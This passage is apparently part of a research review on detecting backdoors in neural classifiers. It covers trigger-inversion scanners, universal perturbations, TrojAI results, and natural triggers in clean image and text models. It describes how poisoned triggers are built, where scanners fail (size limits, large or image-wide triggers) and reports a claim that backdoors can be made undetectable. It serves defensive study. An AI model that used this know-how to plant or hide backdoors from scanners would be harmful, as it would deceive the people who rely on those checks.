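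Neural Cleanse also shows that a large average gap between clean and backdoored models does not rule out false alarms. Its patterns were 13.6 times larger on clean traffic-sign models than on backdoored ones, yet it flagged a fifth of the clean models. The outlier test compares classes within one model, so a single class that is unusually easy to reach is enough to get a clean model flagged.

### Where the errors go

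Poisoning can also change which wrong label a model gives. *Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) computed a separate untargeted adversarial perturbation for each image. With changes limited to 8/255, an infected model's errors leaned towards the attacker's class, while a clean model's errors showed no obvious preference. At 32/255 the perturbations overwhelmed the model and nearly every image got a wrong label, so the test has to use a moderate strength.

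Each image gets its own perturbation, so these perturbations are not universal, but they suggest that for many images the easiest way to cause a wrong label is now to exploit the backdoor. A preference for certain classes does not prove poisoning, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that universal perturbations also push images into a few dominant labels on clean networks. Wang, Shi and colleagues set their alarm threshold at an anomaly index of 3.5 for CIFAR-10, 6.5 for GTSRB and 10 for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. They may have needed higher thresholds because clean models with more classes have more uneven errors.

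The same study shows that the choice of norm affects which backdoors a perturbation reveals. It compared models with a patch trigger to models with a blended trigger, a faint picture laid over the whole image. When changes were limited to 8/255 inside a square in the corner, the blended backdoors became easy to detect once the square was larger than 16 by 16 pixels, but the patch backdoors produced only a weak signal. When the square was 2 by 2 pixels and the limit on the change was raised, the patch backdoors gradually appeared, but the blended ones were hard to activate. A perturbation reveals a backdoor only if its area and strength roughly suit the trigger, and the defender doesn't know the trigger.

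Their detector therefore tries a series of perturbations, starting with a weak one over the whole image and moving to stronger ones over smaller areas. It detected at least 98% of the blended backdoors on all three datasets. When triggers changed from image to image, it detected 37% of backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 13% on Tiny-ImageNet. USB detected 15 out of 15 for the same kind of attack, but on a different set of networks, and each team tested its own method.

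A repair experiment gives better evidence that the perturbations and the trigger use the same mechanism. Wang, Shi and colleagues briefly retrained infected CIFAR-10 models on perturbed images with the correct labels. This reduced the success rate of the attacker's patch from 99.5% to 2.0%, and that of the blended trigger from 100% to 0.7%. Retraining with the real triggers reduced the rates only slightly further, to 0.2% and 0.4%. When they used random noise instead of the perturbations, the patch still succeeded 97.7% of the time and the blended trigger 35.6%.

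### Detectors trained on other models

USB and the error test apply a rule that a person wrote. Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020), in *Cassandra*, left the rule to a neural network, which they trained on the universal perturbations of many clean and poisoned models. These perturbations have no target class, so the program doesn't need a separate search for each class. For each model, the network receives perturbations limited by the L∞ and L2 norms, a crop of the 50 by 50 pixel region where each is strongest, and a number called the attack difficulty:

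γ = E / S

E is the L1 norm of the perturbation, and S is the share of images whose label it changes. Zhang and colleagues expected poisoning to lower γ, alter the decision boundaries that shape the perturbation, and make the model more sensitive to small local patterns.

Cassandra correctly classified 94.4% of the MNIST models, and 92.5% and 92.0% of the models in two traffic-sign sets from the TrojAI competition, which had 200 and 1,000 models. Neural Cleanse scored 76.6%, 67.5% and 74.0% on the same three sets. Half the TrojAI models were clean, so guessing would score 50% there. For the smaller TrojAI set, Cassandra also performed well on the organisers' server, which used models that the competitors had not seen.

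The size of the perturbation accounted for only part of this. On the set of 200 models, the detector with a single L∞ perturbation reached 77.5% accuracy without the attack difficulty γ and 82.5% with it. With ten perturbations of each kind, adding γ raised accuracy from 85.0% to 92.5%. These gains amount to two or three models in a test set of 40. Most of the accuracy came from the appearance of the perturbation, although Zhang and colleagues did not report the detector's accuracy with γ alone.

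The patterns in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, by Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, are further from the original universal perturbations because they are complete artificial images, which the defender feeds to the model on their own instead of adding them to other images. A small classifier then uses the class scores to predict whether the model is poisoned. Kolouri and colleagues optimised the images and the classifier together on hundreds of clean and poisoned models. They think each image becomes a collection of many possible triggers, to which a poisoned model is likely to react.

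They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random poisoned model gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. With ten patterns, the AUC was 1.00 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.90 and 0.96 on two kinds of traffic-sign network, and 0.92 on Tiny-ImageNet. The triggers in the test models did not appear in the detector's training. Checking a traffic-sign model took about 20 milliseconds, compared with about 30 minutes for a simplified version of Neural Cleanse.

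Poisoning can leave traces crude enough to detect with random noise images, which were tested as a control in place of optimised ones. On MNIST, a single noise image gave an AUC of 0.94 for models trained on one poisoned image for every two clean ones. When Kolouri and colleagues reduced the ratio to 1%, the noise test fell to almost 60%, while the optimised patterns stayed above 95%. On the other datasets, noise never exceeded an AUC of 0.68, even at the higher poisoning ratio.

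Both detectors depend on being trained on models that resemble the suspect one. Cassandra still performed well when the trigger changed between two MNIST types, scoring 90.0% and 91.7%. The litmus patterns' performance fell more when only the trigger's size changed. Their AUC was 0.83 when they were trained on 7 by 7 triggers and tested on 5 by 5 ones, and 0.80 the other way round. The patterns also failed against an attacker who had complete access to the detector and trained the poisoned model to pass it. Kolouri and colleagues call such access "often impractical". They also found that these models' scores still differed from those of clean models, so a retrained detector might catch them.

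### When a trigger and a universal perturbation compete

A universal perturbation can also help to find triggered images. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*, computed one from 300 clean images and added it to every incoming image. If the model changes its label, the image is probably clean, because the perturbation had its intended effect. If the label stays the same, Xue and colleagues conclude that the image carries a trigger, since something in it may be stronger than the perturbation.

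The test caught 99.6% of triggered images on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), 99.8% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on GTSRB. It still caught at least 96% when the trigger was 80% transparent. The implanted response is evidently strong enough to survive a pattern that changes the label of most clean images. Perturbations computed separately for each image worked less well, and one method caught only 65% of triggered images. For a triggered image, such a perturbation is computed to change the attacker's label, so it tends to damage the trigger.

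The test also flagged 9.3% of clean images on Fashion-MNIST, 10.2% on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on GTSRB. One possible reason is that universal perturbations have dominant labels. An image that already belongs to the dominant class would keep its label and be flagged, and one class makes up a tenth of the images in the first two datasets but a much smaller share of GTSRB, which has 43 classes. If one CIFAR-10 image in a thousand carried a trigger, the test would raise about a hundred false alarms for every image with a trigger.

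Xue and colleagues also treat a flagged image as a sign that the model is backdoored. This doesn't follow, since the universal perturbations of clean ImageNet networks left between 6% and 22% of labels unchanged. They tested only backdoored models, so their results don't show how the test would classify a clean one.

### One backdoor, many triggers

A model poisoned with one trigger learns to respond to many. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, poisoned a CIFAR-10 network with a single 3 by 3 pattern and ran trigger inversion repeatedly from different random starting points. The recovered patterns varied widely and formed a continuous set in the space of all 3 by 3 patterns. Many had a higher attack success rate than the original trigger.

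They then tried to capture the whole set with a generator, a network G that turns random numbers z into patterns. Let F be the average probability that the poisoned model gives the target class when it sees test images with a given pattern. For a chosen level β, the program trains the generator to minimise

max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α·H

The first term penalizes patterns that fall short of β. H estimates how varied the patterns are, and α sets the weight of that variety. The generator therefore produces as many different patterns as it can while keeping them effective. Repeating this for several values of β covers the set from weak triggers to strong ones.

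Retraining a poisoned model on a variety of recovered patterns removes the backdoor more reliably than retraining on one. Qiao and colleagues tested 51 black-and-white triggers and a number of coloured ones, which initially succeeded between 92.3% and 99.8% of the time. Retraining the models on generated patterns with correct labels reduced the rate to between 1.2% and 5.9%. When they used a single recovered pattern instead, the rate ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%, depending on how close that pattern was to the attacker's. Their method requires the approximate size of the trigger, which a defender would have to guess.

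Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, concluded that if many patterns work as triggers, someone with the model but neither the original trigger nor the training data can find one and use it. They tested this on ImageNet classifiers with two or five classes, poisoned by three different methods. The original trigger was a 30 by 30 square of random colours, which covers less than 2% of the image.

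Adversarial examples of an ordinary network look like noise, so Sun and colleagues first made each classifier more robust by adding random noise to its inputs, removing the noise with a second network and taking the most frequent answer. If the classifier was poisoned, large adversarial perturbations of this robust version contained conspicuous patches of colour. A person then chose one of these patches as the new trigger for the original classifier.

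| Poisoning method and classifier | Attacker's trigger | Alternative trigger | Trigger from Qiao and colleagues' method | Random crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, two classes | 91.6% | 98.8% | 65.3% | 20.4% |
| BadNets, five classes | 72.6% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 11.0% |
| Hidden trigger, two classes | 94.0% | 99.8% | 54.9% | 14.9% |
| Hidden trigger, five classes | 74.6% | 82.3% | 50.3% | 14.3% |
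| Clean-label, two classes | 90.0% | 93.8% | 35.9% | 8.2% |
| Clean-label, five classes | 59.0% | 67.9% | 40.1% | 18.0% |

The alternative triggers worked better than the attacker's in all six cases, but some of the margins are small, and the two-class tests used only 50 images. For the five-class BadNets model, the 89.2% is from the best of several alternatives, so the comparison with the attacker's single trigger favours the alternatives. Qiao and colleagues' method may have produced weaker results because the patterns were larger, since a 30 by 30 colour patch consists of 2,700 numbers and a 3 by 3 patch of 27.

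Sun and colleagues also tested their method on 20 poisoned models from each of the first four TrojAI rounds, without knowing the triggers. They excluded image-filter triggers, which the method cannot handle. The average success rate fell from 98.8% in the first round to 82.2% in the fourth, as the backdoors became more complex.

Because the method depends heavily on human choice, they repeated the test with 15 people who knew some machine learning but were unfamiliar with backdoors. The participants, in three groups of five, classified 50 TrojAI models as clean or poisoned. Those with the full method were right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw adversarial examples of the unmodified classifier and 52% for those who saw only saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence the label. Triggers made with the full method succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned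 models and 6% on clean ones.

The gap between 97% and 6% is the best evidence that the poisoning caused the weakness. Sun and colleagues also applied their method to clean ImageNet classifiers, which made few errors on the patched images. The result was less clear for two clean TrojAI models, which classified "more than half" of the patched images correctly, so the patches may have caused errors on a substantial minority. Sun and colleagues also tested clean models only with patches made by their own method. Brown and colleagues used an optimiser to fit patches to the model, and those patches did fool clean classifiers. Sun and colleagues' results therefore show that poisoning makes effective patches much easier to find, but not that clean models have none.

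A poisoned model does not respond to every variation of its trigger. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, poisoned CIFAR-10 networks with a small black and grey square, always in the same corner. Moving the square by two or three pixels reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also weakened the attack, while brightening them had no effect. Flipping each image before classification cut the success rate to about 1% and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point.

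Differences in training explain most of the apparent conflict. Qiao and colleagues and Sun and colleagues placed the trigger at random positions in the poisoned images, so their models learned that position didn't matter. Li and colleagues kept the trigger in a fixed position, so their models learned the position as part of the trigger. When Li and colleagues varied the poisoned images during training, this sensitivity to position largely disappeared. The set of patterns that activate the backdoor therefore depends on what the attacker varied, and a scanner may return any of them.

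### Universal perturbations as implanted triggers

An attacker can also use a clean model's universal perturbation as the backdoor trigger. The perturbation already fools the clean model to some degree, and poisoning makes it more reliable.

Such a trigger undermines the most natural test of a suspicious pattern's origin, which is to try the pattern on a clean model. Wang and Zhao note that universal perturbations often work on networks with a different architecture or training method. A defender who finds that the pattern also fools a clean reference model could mistake it for an ordinary weakness and accept a poisoned model. For the same reason, Wang and Zhao set out to measure how far their own triggers and those of earlier attacks already behave as universal perturbations. An attack success rate measured only after poisoning does not show how much of the effect the poisoning produced.

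Scanners that rely on a pattern's size may also struggle to detect a trigger that already worked before poisoning. In the textbook case, poisoning gives one class a much smaller pattern than it had before. With a trigger that already worked, the change may be slight, and the defender has no clean copy of the model to compare against. The trigger may also be spread thinly over the whole image, where a search for a small mask is least effective. Repair is less affected, because the defender can retrain on images containing a harmful pattern, with the correct labels, without knowing where the pattern came from.

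Some tampering may leave nothing to measure. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) claims that a backdoor can be built so that no efficient algorithm can detect its traces, provided a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers assume.

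## Why scanners raise false alarms on clean models

A scanner based on trigger inversion raises a false alarm when one class of a clean model needs a much smaller pattern than the others. In the invented ten-class model described earlier, the infected class had a mask of size 12 and an anomaly index of 2.91. Suppose now that nobody has tampered with the model, and that its smallest mask, of size 35, is a natural trigger:

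35, 60, 75, 82, 90, 98, 104, 113, 121, 140

The median is still 94 and the median distance from it is still 19, so the class at 35 has an index of 59 / (1.4826 × 19) = 2.09. This is above the threshold of 2, so the scanner reports a backdoor. An implanted trigger of size 35 would have produced the same list. Raising the threshold to 2.5 would prevent this false alarm, but the scanner would then miss any implanted trigger with a mask larger than about 24.

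The alarm also depends on how similar the other classes' mask sizes are. If they were 85, 88, 90, 93, 95, 97, 100, 103 and 106, a class with a mask size of 60 would have an index of 3.82. That is higher than the index of the real backdoor with a mask size of 12, although 60 is almost two-thirds of the median.

### Classes that differ in a small detail

The second round of the TrojAI competition produced many false alarms on clean models. *Ex-Ray* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) used them to test a filter that discards a trigger if its features already distinguish the victim class from the target class.

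The organisers of that round generated the images artificially by placing a made-up traffic sign, usually a coloured shape with a symbol in the middle, on a random background from KITTI, a collection of street scenes. Then they varied the position, tilt, lighting, sharpness and weather. Each model learned to distinguish 5 to 25 signs and used one of 22 network architectures. Competitors received 552 clean models and 552 with a backdoor. Half of the backdoors responded to a polygon on the sign, and the other half to an Instagram filter applied to the image.

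Liu, Shen and colleagues looked for backdoors that work on a single victim class. Searching for these makes false alarms more likely, because a pattern only has to overcome the features of one class, and a model with 25 classes has 600 ordered pairs of victim and target classes where one might exist.

In clean model 123, two classes are blue octagonal signs that differ only in the small symbol at the centre. ABS searched for a pattern that would make the model classify one sign as the other, and found a small patch resembling the target's symbol. The patch was about as small as an implanted trigger because the symbol was the only difference between the signs. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse wrongly reported the model as backdoored.

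A natural trigger need not look like the target class. In another clean model, even the central symbols of two signs were similar, and the pattern that ABS found looked arbitrary. Liu, Shen and colleagues suggest that almost any small disturbance may be enough to confuse two classes that are so similar. A person inspecting the pattern would not recognise an antler or symbol in it, and might well take it for an attacker's mark.

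Scanners that measure a model's sensitivity to perturbations, without reconstructing a trigger, have the same problem. If two clean classes are very similar, a slight perturbation moves images from one to the other, much as it would in a model with a backdoor between them.

### Classes with a compact, strong feature

Classes that look quite different can also have a small natural trigger if one of them has a distinctive part that fits into a small area. Deer antlers are an early example. Liu, Lee and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to obtain an antler-like pattern from a network whose backdoor led to "airplane", so the pattern was unrelated to the attacker's trigger. In the later Ex-Ray experiments, ABS also returned an antler-like pattern for the deer class.

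The same thing happens on photographs. Liu, Shen and colleagues downloaded a clean ImageNet model and found a 25 by 25 pixel patch showing what look like the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird. When they placed it in the top left corner of hummingbird pictures, the model classified 78% of them as juncos. The patch covers just over 1% of a 224 by 224 pixel picture. Its success rate is within the range achieved by the implanted triggers in Sun and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, though those triggers had to work on every class of a much smaller classifier.

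Natural triggers can be nearly as small as implanted ones on CIFAR-10 too. The recovered triggers had an average size of 25.8 in five clean models and 19 in five backdoored models.

However, a compact feature does not always cause an alarm. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse flagged none of the clean CIFAR-10 networks, although they all have a deer class and an airplane class. If most classes of a model have some compact feature, the smallest pattern may not stand out. Neural Cleanse also had to find a pattern that works on every other class, and it searched with the whole training set, which rules out many patterns that would fool only a few images.

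### Large implanted triggers

Implanted triggers do not have to be small. Liu, Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker has limited reason to keep a trigger tiny, because it plays no part in the model's normal operation and nobody sees it until the attack. In the second TrojAI round, the implanted polygons ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels.

ABS puts a fixed limit on the size of the pattern it can return. It will probably miss an implanted trigger much larger than the limit, and it will flag a clean model if any of the model's natural triggers fits within the limit. Raising the limit therefore catches more backdoors but also flags more clean models. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, enough to cover the largest polygon, ABS could flag more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

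The next table shows how ABS performed on patch-like triggers at the limits that Liu, Shen and colleagues chose. The last three rows cover attacks with large triggers. A reflection attack overlays a faint image, as if the photo were taken through glass. A composite attack is triggered when features from two ordinary classes, such as a car and an airplane, appear together. A hidden-trigger attack poisons the training data without showing the trigger in it, and needed a 60 by 60 patch to work well on ImageNet.

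| Models | Size limit in pixels | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, polygons | 900 | 254 of 276 | 218 of 552 |
| TrojAI round 3, polygons | 1,600 | 235 of 252 | 208 of 504 |
| TrojAI round 4, polygons | 1,200 | 137 of 143 | 355 of 504 |
| CIFAR-10, reflection | 256 | 5 of 5 | 17 of 20 |
| CIFAR-10, composite | 600 | 5 of 5 | 20 of 20 |
| ImageNet, hidden trigger | 4,000 | 6 of 6 | 16 of 17 |

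In round 2, ABS classified 71% of the 828 models correctly, compared with the 67% it would have got by calling every model clean. Neural Cleanse did worse, wrongly flagging 332 of the 552 clean models and detecting 180 of 252 backdoored ones.

The 17 clean ImageNet models came from torchvision, a widely used library of image models. ABS flagged 7 of them in a separate test with smaller patch triggers. With a limit of 4,000 pixels it flagged 16, and one of the patterns it returned resembled a pair of jeans, the target class. If the limit is high enough, every competent classifier has a natural trigger for every class. Liu, Shen and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which 80% of any picture is replaced with part of a picture from another class and the model very probably assigns it to that other class.

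Reese and colleagues' final report on TrojAI gives a more direct measurement of the effect of patch size. For an image classification and object detection round, the testers computed patches for models trained on 256 by 256 pixel pictures of traffic signs. Reese and colleagues report that squares 48 pixels wide in the top right corner worked consistently on both clean and poisoned models. At 16 pixels, the typical success rate was below 20%, although some attacks on some models still did well. Black squares and random noise in the same corner had no effect, so size alone did not explain why the computed patches worked.

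### How far to trust the counts

Liu, Shen and colleagues write that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in round 2 had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from implanted ones. This estimate probably comes from their ABS scan rather than a separate examination of the models, because ABS flagged 218 of them (39.5%) at a limit of 900 pixels. The team chose the limits so that ABS would miss few backdoors and leave their filter many natural triggers to remove. A competitor using ABS alone would have chosen a stricter setting.

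Scanners other than ABS had the same difficulty. Most competitors in round 2 had an AUC below 0.80, which Liu, Shen and colleagues attribute to false alarms. When they combined a simple threshold with the trigger search developed by a team from the research institute SRI, the combination flagged 272 of the 552 clean models. The team's complete scanner, which passed the search results to a classifier trained on 800 of the models, flagged only 17 of 158 clean models and still detected 120 of 146 backdoored ones. The search results therefore contain more information than a simple threshold uses, but the classifier learned from hundreds of labelled models from the same source, which someone checking a single downloaded model rarely has.

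Reese and colleagues looked for clean models that most of the competing detectors misclassified, but found too few in round 2 to analyze further. This suggests that the detectors did not all fail on the same models. If natural triggers were the main cause of the false alarms, which models raised them depended a good deal on the scanner.

### Few images and adversarial training

Scanners can also raise more false alarms when they have fewer clean images. In round 4, the organisers cut the number of clean images they supplied from 10–20 to 2–5, and ABS then flagged 70% of the clean models. Liu, Shen and colleagues explain that with so few images it is very easy to find a pattern that changes the label of all of them but would fail on others. Such a pattern is an accident of the sample rather than a natural trigger, and testing it on more images would show this.

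After round 2, IARPA tried to make natural triggers rarer through adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples with the correct labels. IARPA wanted to increase the distance between classes so that a small patch could no longer move an image from one class to another. At the same size limit, ABS flagged a smaller share of clean models in round 3 than in round 2, but it still flagged many when the limit was high.

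Results from later rounds complicate this explanation. Reese and colleagues compared the clean models that most detectors misclassified with random groups of clean models from the same round. In round 4, the only training setting that clearly distinguished the misclassified models was adversarial training strength, which tended to be higher. The number of classes and the network architecture made no significant difference. In round 5, which used text models, half of the misclassified models had also been trained on a collection of grocery reviews, one of eleven datasets.

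Both findings could be true, because adversarial training may remove some small natural triggers and also change a model in ways that confuse detectors developed for other models. Reese and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish a cause, and many clean models with strong adversarial training caused no false alarms. The comparison also covers every kind of detector, while the round 3 result concerns only ABS.

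### Excluding patterns by their appearance

In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to prevent false alarms by changing what the search looks for. They ran Neural Cleanse's search on one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign network and studied the misleading patterns it returned. Some were far too large, and others were scattered over the picture in small pieces. A few had a plausible size and shape but covered the traffic sign itself. On the backdoored network, the search also returned patterns that covered the implanted trigger and extended beyond it. These are poor reconstructions of a real trigger, so they cannot occur on a clean model.

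TABOR adds a penalty for each of the four problems to Neural Cleanse's objective. As before, m is the mask and Δ is the pattern. Δ' = (1 − m)·Δ is the part of the pattern outside the mask.

- Against oversized patterns, it adds the L1 and L2 norms of m and Δ'.
- Against scattered patterns, it adds the squared differences between neighbouring entries of m, and likewise of Δ'. In a mask of zeros and ones, a 4 by 4 block away from the border has a penalty of 16, while 16 isolated pixels have a penalty of 64.
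- Against patterns that block the sign, it adds loss(y, f((1 − m)·x)), where y is the correct class. This is high if the model no longer recognises the image once the program has blanked out the area under the mask.
- Against overlaid patterns, it adds loss(t, f(m·Δ)). This is high if the model does not assign the pattern to the target class t when it sees the pattern alone, without an image behind it.

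The last penalty is based on methods that explain a model's decision by finding the smallest set of features that produces it. If the trigger causes the misclassification, the trigger alone should be enough to cause it.

Guo and colleagues also replaced the mask size in the outlier test with a score that combines these criteria:

score = log(area) + log(roughness) − log(a₁) − log(a₂) − log(a₃)

Area is the share of pixels the pattern covers, and roughness is the scatter measure, scaled by image size. The three rates are the pattern's attack success rate (a₁), the model's accuracy after the program cuts out the pattern (a₂), and how often the model recognises the target class from the important features alone (a₃). A low score is suspicious.

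Guo and colleagues tested TABOR on 40 backdoored networks, half trained on traffic signs and half on 50 ImageNet classes. The triggers were squares or Firefox logos of various sizes in the corners of the picture. They report that TABOR correctly determined whether a network had a backdoor, while Neural Cleanse missed many backdoors and raised a false alarm on a clean network. TABOR also usually recovered the triggers more accurately. For an 8 by 8 square in the bottom right corner of a traffic sign picture, 95% of the area TABOR recovered lay inside the real trigger, compared with 58% for Neural Cleanse.

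These experiments provide little evidence about false alarms, because the main comparison lists only one clean entry for each dataset. On the backdoored networks, TABOR typically also flagged classes that the attacker had not targeted. In a later comparison by Xu and colleagues, TABOR did no better than Neural Cleanse on 65 clean CIFAR-10 models: it flagged one, and Neural Cleanse flagged none. Of 100 networks with ordinary patch triggers, TABOR detected 92 and Neural Cleanse 93.

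The penalties also cannot exclude a small natural trigger such as the junco patch. The first two penalties are low because the patch is small and compact, and the third is low because a patch in the corner of the picture leaves the hummingbird visible. The fourth may even favour the patch, because the model could plausibly recognise a junco from its eyes and beak without any background. The patch's 78% success rate would hardly affect its score, since an otherwise equal pattern that works every time but covers 28% more area gets the same score.

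Penalising candidate triggers that block the main object could help with the blue octagons, where the natural trigger covers the symbol that identifies the sign. The penalty assumes that attackers put their triggers in a corner, away from the main object. But the TrojAI organisers stamped their polygons onto the signs, so the penalty could also have counted against real triggers.

Guo and colleagues restricted their work to intentionally implanted backdoors and did not claim to solve this problem. They gave two reasons, both from the US Army Research Office's 2019 call for proposals for TrojAI. The first was that ordinary defensive training removes most natural trojans, and the second was that the remaining triggers are fragile and seldom work in the real world. The first reason looks weaker after the later TrojAI rounds, in which adversarially trained clean models still caused false alarms.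 The final TrojAI report gives some support to the second, since the patches computed for clean models were less reliable than implanted triggers.

### Whether a false alarm is a useful warning

Wang and colleagues did not see the extra classes that Neural Cleanse flagged as a problem, because those classes really were easier to reach than the rest. On this view, the flag is a useful warning to the user. Guo and colleagues also considered TABOR's extra flags harmless, because the user would repair the model anyway.

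This is a reasonable reply for a user who wants to know how easily someone could fool the model, because an attacker who has the junco patch can use it whether or not anybody planted it. But Wang and colleagues were discussing extra classes in models that did have a backdoor. If the model is clean, reporting a backdoor wrongly implies that somebody tampered with it. Liu, Shen and colleagues compare backdoor scanners to virus scanners, which people will use only if they rarely flag harmless software. They think users should reject a model with an implanted backdoor as malicious, but can use one with natural backdoors with precautions. They suggest that developers publish a measure of how similar each model's classes are, so that users know which natural triggers to expect.

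Repair may also be harder when the trigger is natural. Liu, Shen and colleagues retrained the five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models on images with the recovered triggers and the correct labels, using the same repair budget for each. In the backdoored models, the average size of the smallest trigger rose from 19 to 97, and accuracy fell from 86.4% to 85.4%. In the clean models, the average size rose only from 25.8 to 60.2, while accuracy fell from 88.7% to 85.9%. Ten models are a small sample, but the difference makes sense because a model can learn to ignore an attacker's square without losing useful information, whereas antlers are good evidence that a picture shows a deer.

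## The claim that ordinary models contain natural backdoors

Liu, Shen and colleagues found the junco patch while studying a scanner's false alarms. Tao and colleagues looked for natural triggers deliberately. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), they searched 56 published models, which they assumed nobody had tampered with, for counterparts of the backdoors that attackers implant. They report finding 315 and conclude that an attacker often doesn't need to poison anything.

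They compare backdoors to security holes in ordinary software. A programmer can plant a hole on purpose, but many holes are mistakes, and an intruder can exploit either. If training leaves similar holes by accident, ruling out tampering doesn't show that a model is safe.

### A definition that leaves out tampering

The definition requires that the model f be accurate on clean images, that one transformation g make f classify most images of a victim class as a target class t, and that people still classify each transformed image g(x) as they classify the original x. None of these conditions concerns tampering.

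Nobody can compute the third condition, because there is no formula for human judgement. In practice, Tao and colleagues replace it with a limit on distance. A function h turns each picture into a description, and g is acceptable if h(g(x)) and h(x) differ by at most β. For a patch, the description is the pixels and the distance is the number of pixels that changed. For a colour filter, which changes every pixel, the description is a set of features that a separate network computes from the picture. The researchers therefore measure the size of a trigger and assume that people would still recognise the image.

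Tao and colleagues also consider natural backdoors a wider category than universal perturbations because the description of a backdoor can be chosen freely. By contrast, they take universal perturbations to be those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which add one pattern to the pixels, keep every change too small to notice and are not targeted at a particular class. This excludes patches, which are easy to notice, and warps, which do not add a pattern.

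### One search for each kind of trigger

Tao and colleagues collected eleven kinds of implanted trigger for images and sorted them into four groups by the description and norm that limit their size. Each group gets its own search, but two formulas cover them all. For a trigger that replaces or overlays pixels, the formula is

g(x) = (1 − m(x))·x + m(x)·Δ(x)

This is the stamping formula of Neural Cleanse, except that the mask and the pattern may now depend on the image. For an ordinary patch they are constants. For the more elaborate triggers, neural networks compute them afresh for each image. The formula for a trigger that alters the whole picture, such as a filter, is

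g(x) = decoder(c(encoder(x)))

The encoder turns the picture into features, a single neural network layer c alters them, and the decoder turns them back into a picture. The search adjusts only c.

In both cases, the program minimises loss(t, f(g(x))) plus a penalty proportional to (distance / β)ᵇ, where b is greater than 1. The penalty is slight for small triggers and rises steeply as they approach the size limit β. Unlike Neural Cleanse, the program looks for the most successful trigger within that limit. A trigger counts as a natural backdoor if it is no larger than the implanted trigger of the same kind.

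For each model, the team tried five or six random target classes for triggers meant to work on every image, and three to five random pairs of classes for triggers with one victim class. Most searches used 100 images for a CIFAR-10 model and 300 for an ImageNet model. The two kinds of trigger that depend most on the image needed 5,000 and 2,000.

The team first ran the searches on models with implanted backdoors. The recovered triggers worked well and most resembled the originals, but some, such as those for composite backdoors, looked different.

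They then tried a trigger outside the eleven kinds, one that changes an image's frequencies. An image can be written as a sum of waves, where broad waves carry large shapes and fine waves carry detail. The search altered mainly the fine waves, which left marks like raindrops on the image. Such triggers made 20 clean models assign an average of 89.40% of images to one chosen class.

### What the search found

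The 56 models comprised 20 ImageNet classifiers, 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse computer programs. The clearest result comes from a patch for VGG16, an ImageNet classifier from torchvision. The patch covers 0.9% of the picture, about 22 by 22 pixels, and causes the model to assign 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to one class. The implanted trigger used for comparison covers 4.6% of the picture.

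Text models had natural triggers too. Adding the word "tomatoes" to positive reviews made one sentiment classifier label about 90% of them negative. All 14 text models had a trigger of at most ten words that succeeded more than 80% of the time.

The next table gives the success rates on the 20 CIFAR-10 models. Each rate is the best result for a model among the target classes tried, averaged over the models.

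| Trigger | Effect on the image | All classes: average | All classes: lowest to highest | One victim class: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Fixed patch in a fixed place | 88.31% | 75.89–95.54% | 94.52% |
| Dynamic | Patch whose look and place vary with the image | 83.58% | 59.10–97.96% | 89.22% |
| Input-aware | Limited number of pixels, in a shape computed for each image | 57.73% | 37.46–82.08% | 46.99% |
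| Composite | Half the image replaced | 99.95% | 99.86–100% | 99.96% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 31.50% | 18.90–46.38% | 44.50% |
| Invisible | Faint noise over the whole image | 95.53% | 73.45–99.60% | 91.22% |
| Blend | Faint picture or pattern over the whole image | 86.39% | 61.34–99.91% | 94.67% |
| Reflection | Faint scene, as if seen in glass | 79.72% | 60.47–91.89% | 83.92% |
| SIG | Faint stripes | 68.65% | 39.32–86.31% | 73.45% |
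| Filter | Colour filter | 67.99% | 29.51–94.41% | 68.31% |
| DFST | Change of style, such as sunrise light | 89.78% | 74.12–98.08% | 96.64% |

Warping is the exception, and Tao and colleagues conclude that it has no natural counterpart. They suggest that clean models don't respond to it because real pictures don't contain such twisted lines. Its 31.50% success rate overstates the effect, because the team measured success over the whole test set, and a tenth of those images already belong to the target class. If those images stay in that class, the warp moves only about 24% of the others into it. The same correction lowers the success rate for patches only from 88% to 87%.

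Three existing scanners found far fewer natural backdoors in the downloaded models. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53, and the improved optimiser from *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization* found 65. But all of these backdoors were patches, whereas the 315 include triggers from all four groups. The gap therefore reflects the narrower range of triggers these scanners look for, and doesn't show that they are bad at finding patches.

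### How demanding the test was

The size limit is based on the size of implanted triggers, which attackers have little reason to shrink. On an ImageNet picture, a limit of 4.6% allows a patch of 48 by 48 pixels, the width at which the TrojAI testers' computed patches worked consistently on clean models. A generous limit makes natural backdoors look more common, but the VGG16 patch would still qualify if the limit were one-fifth as large.

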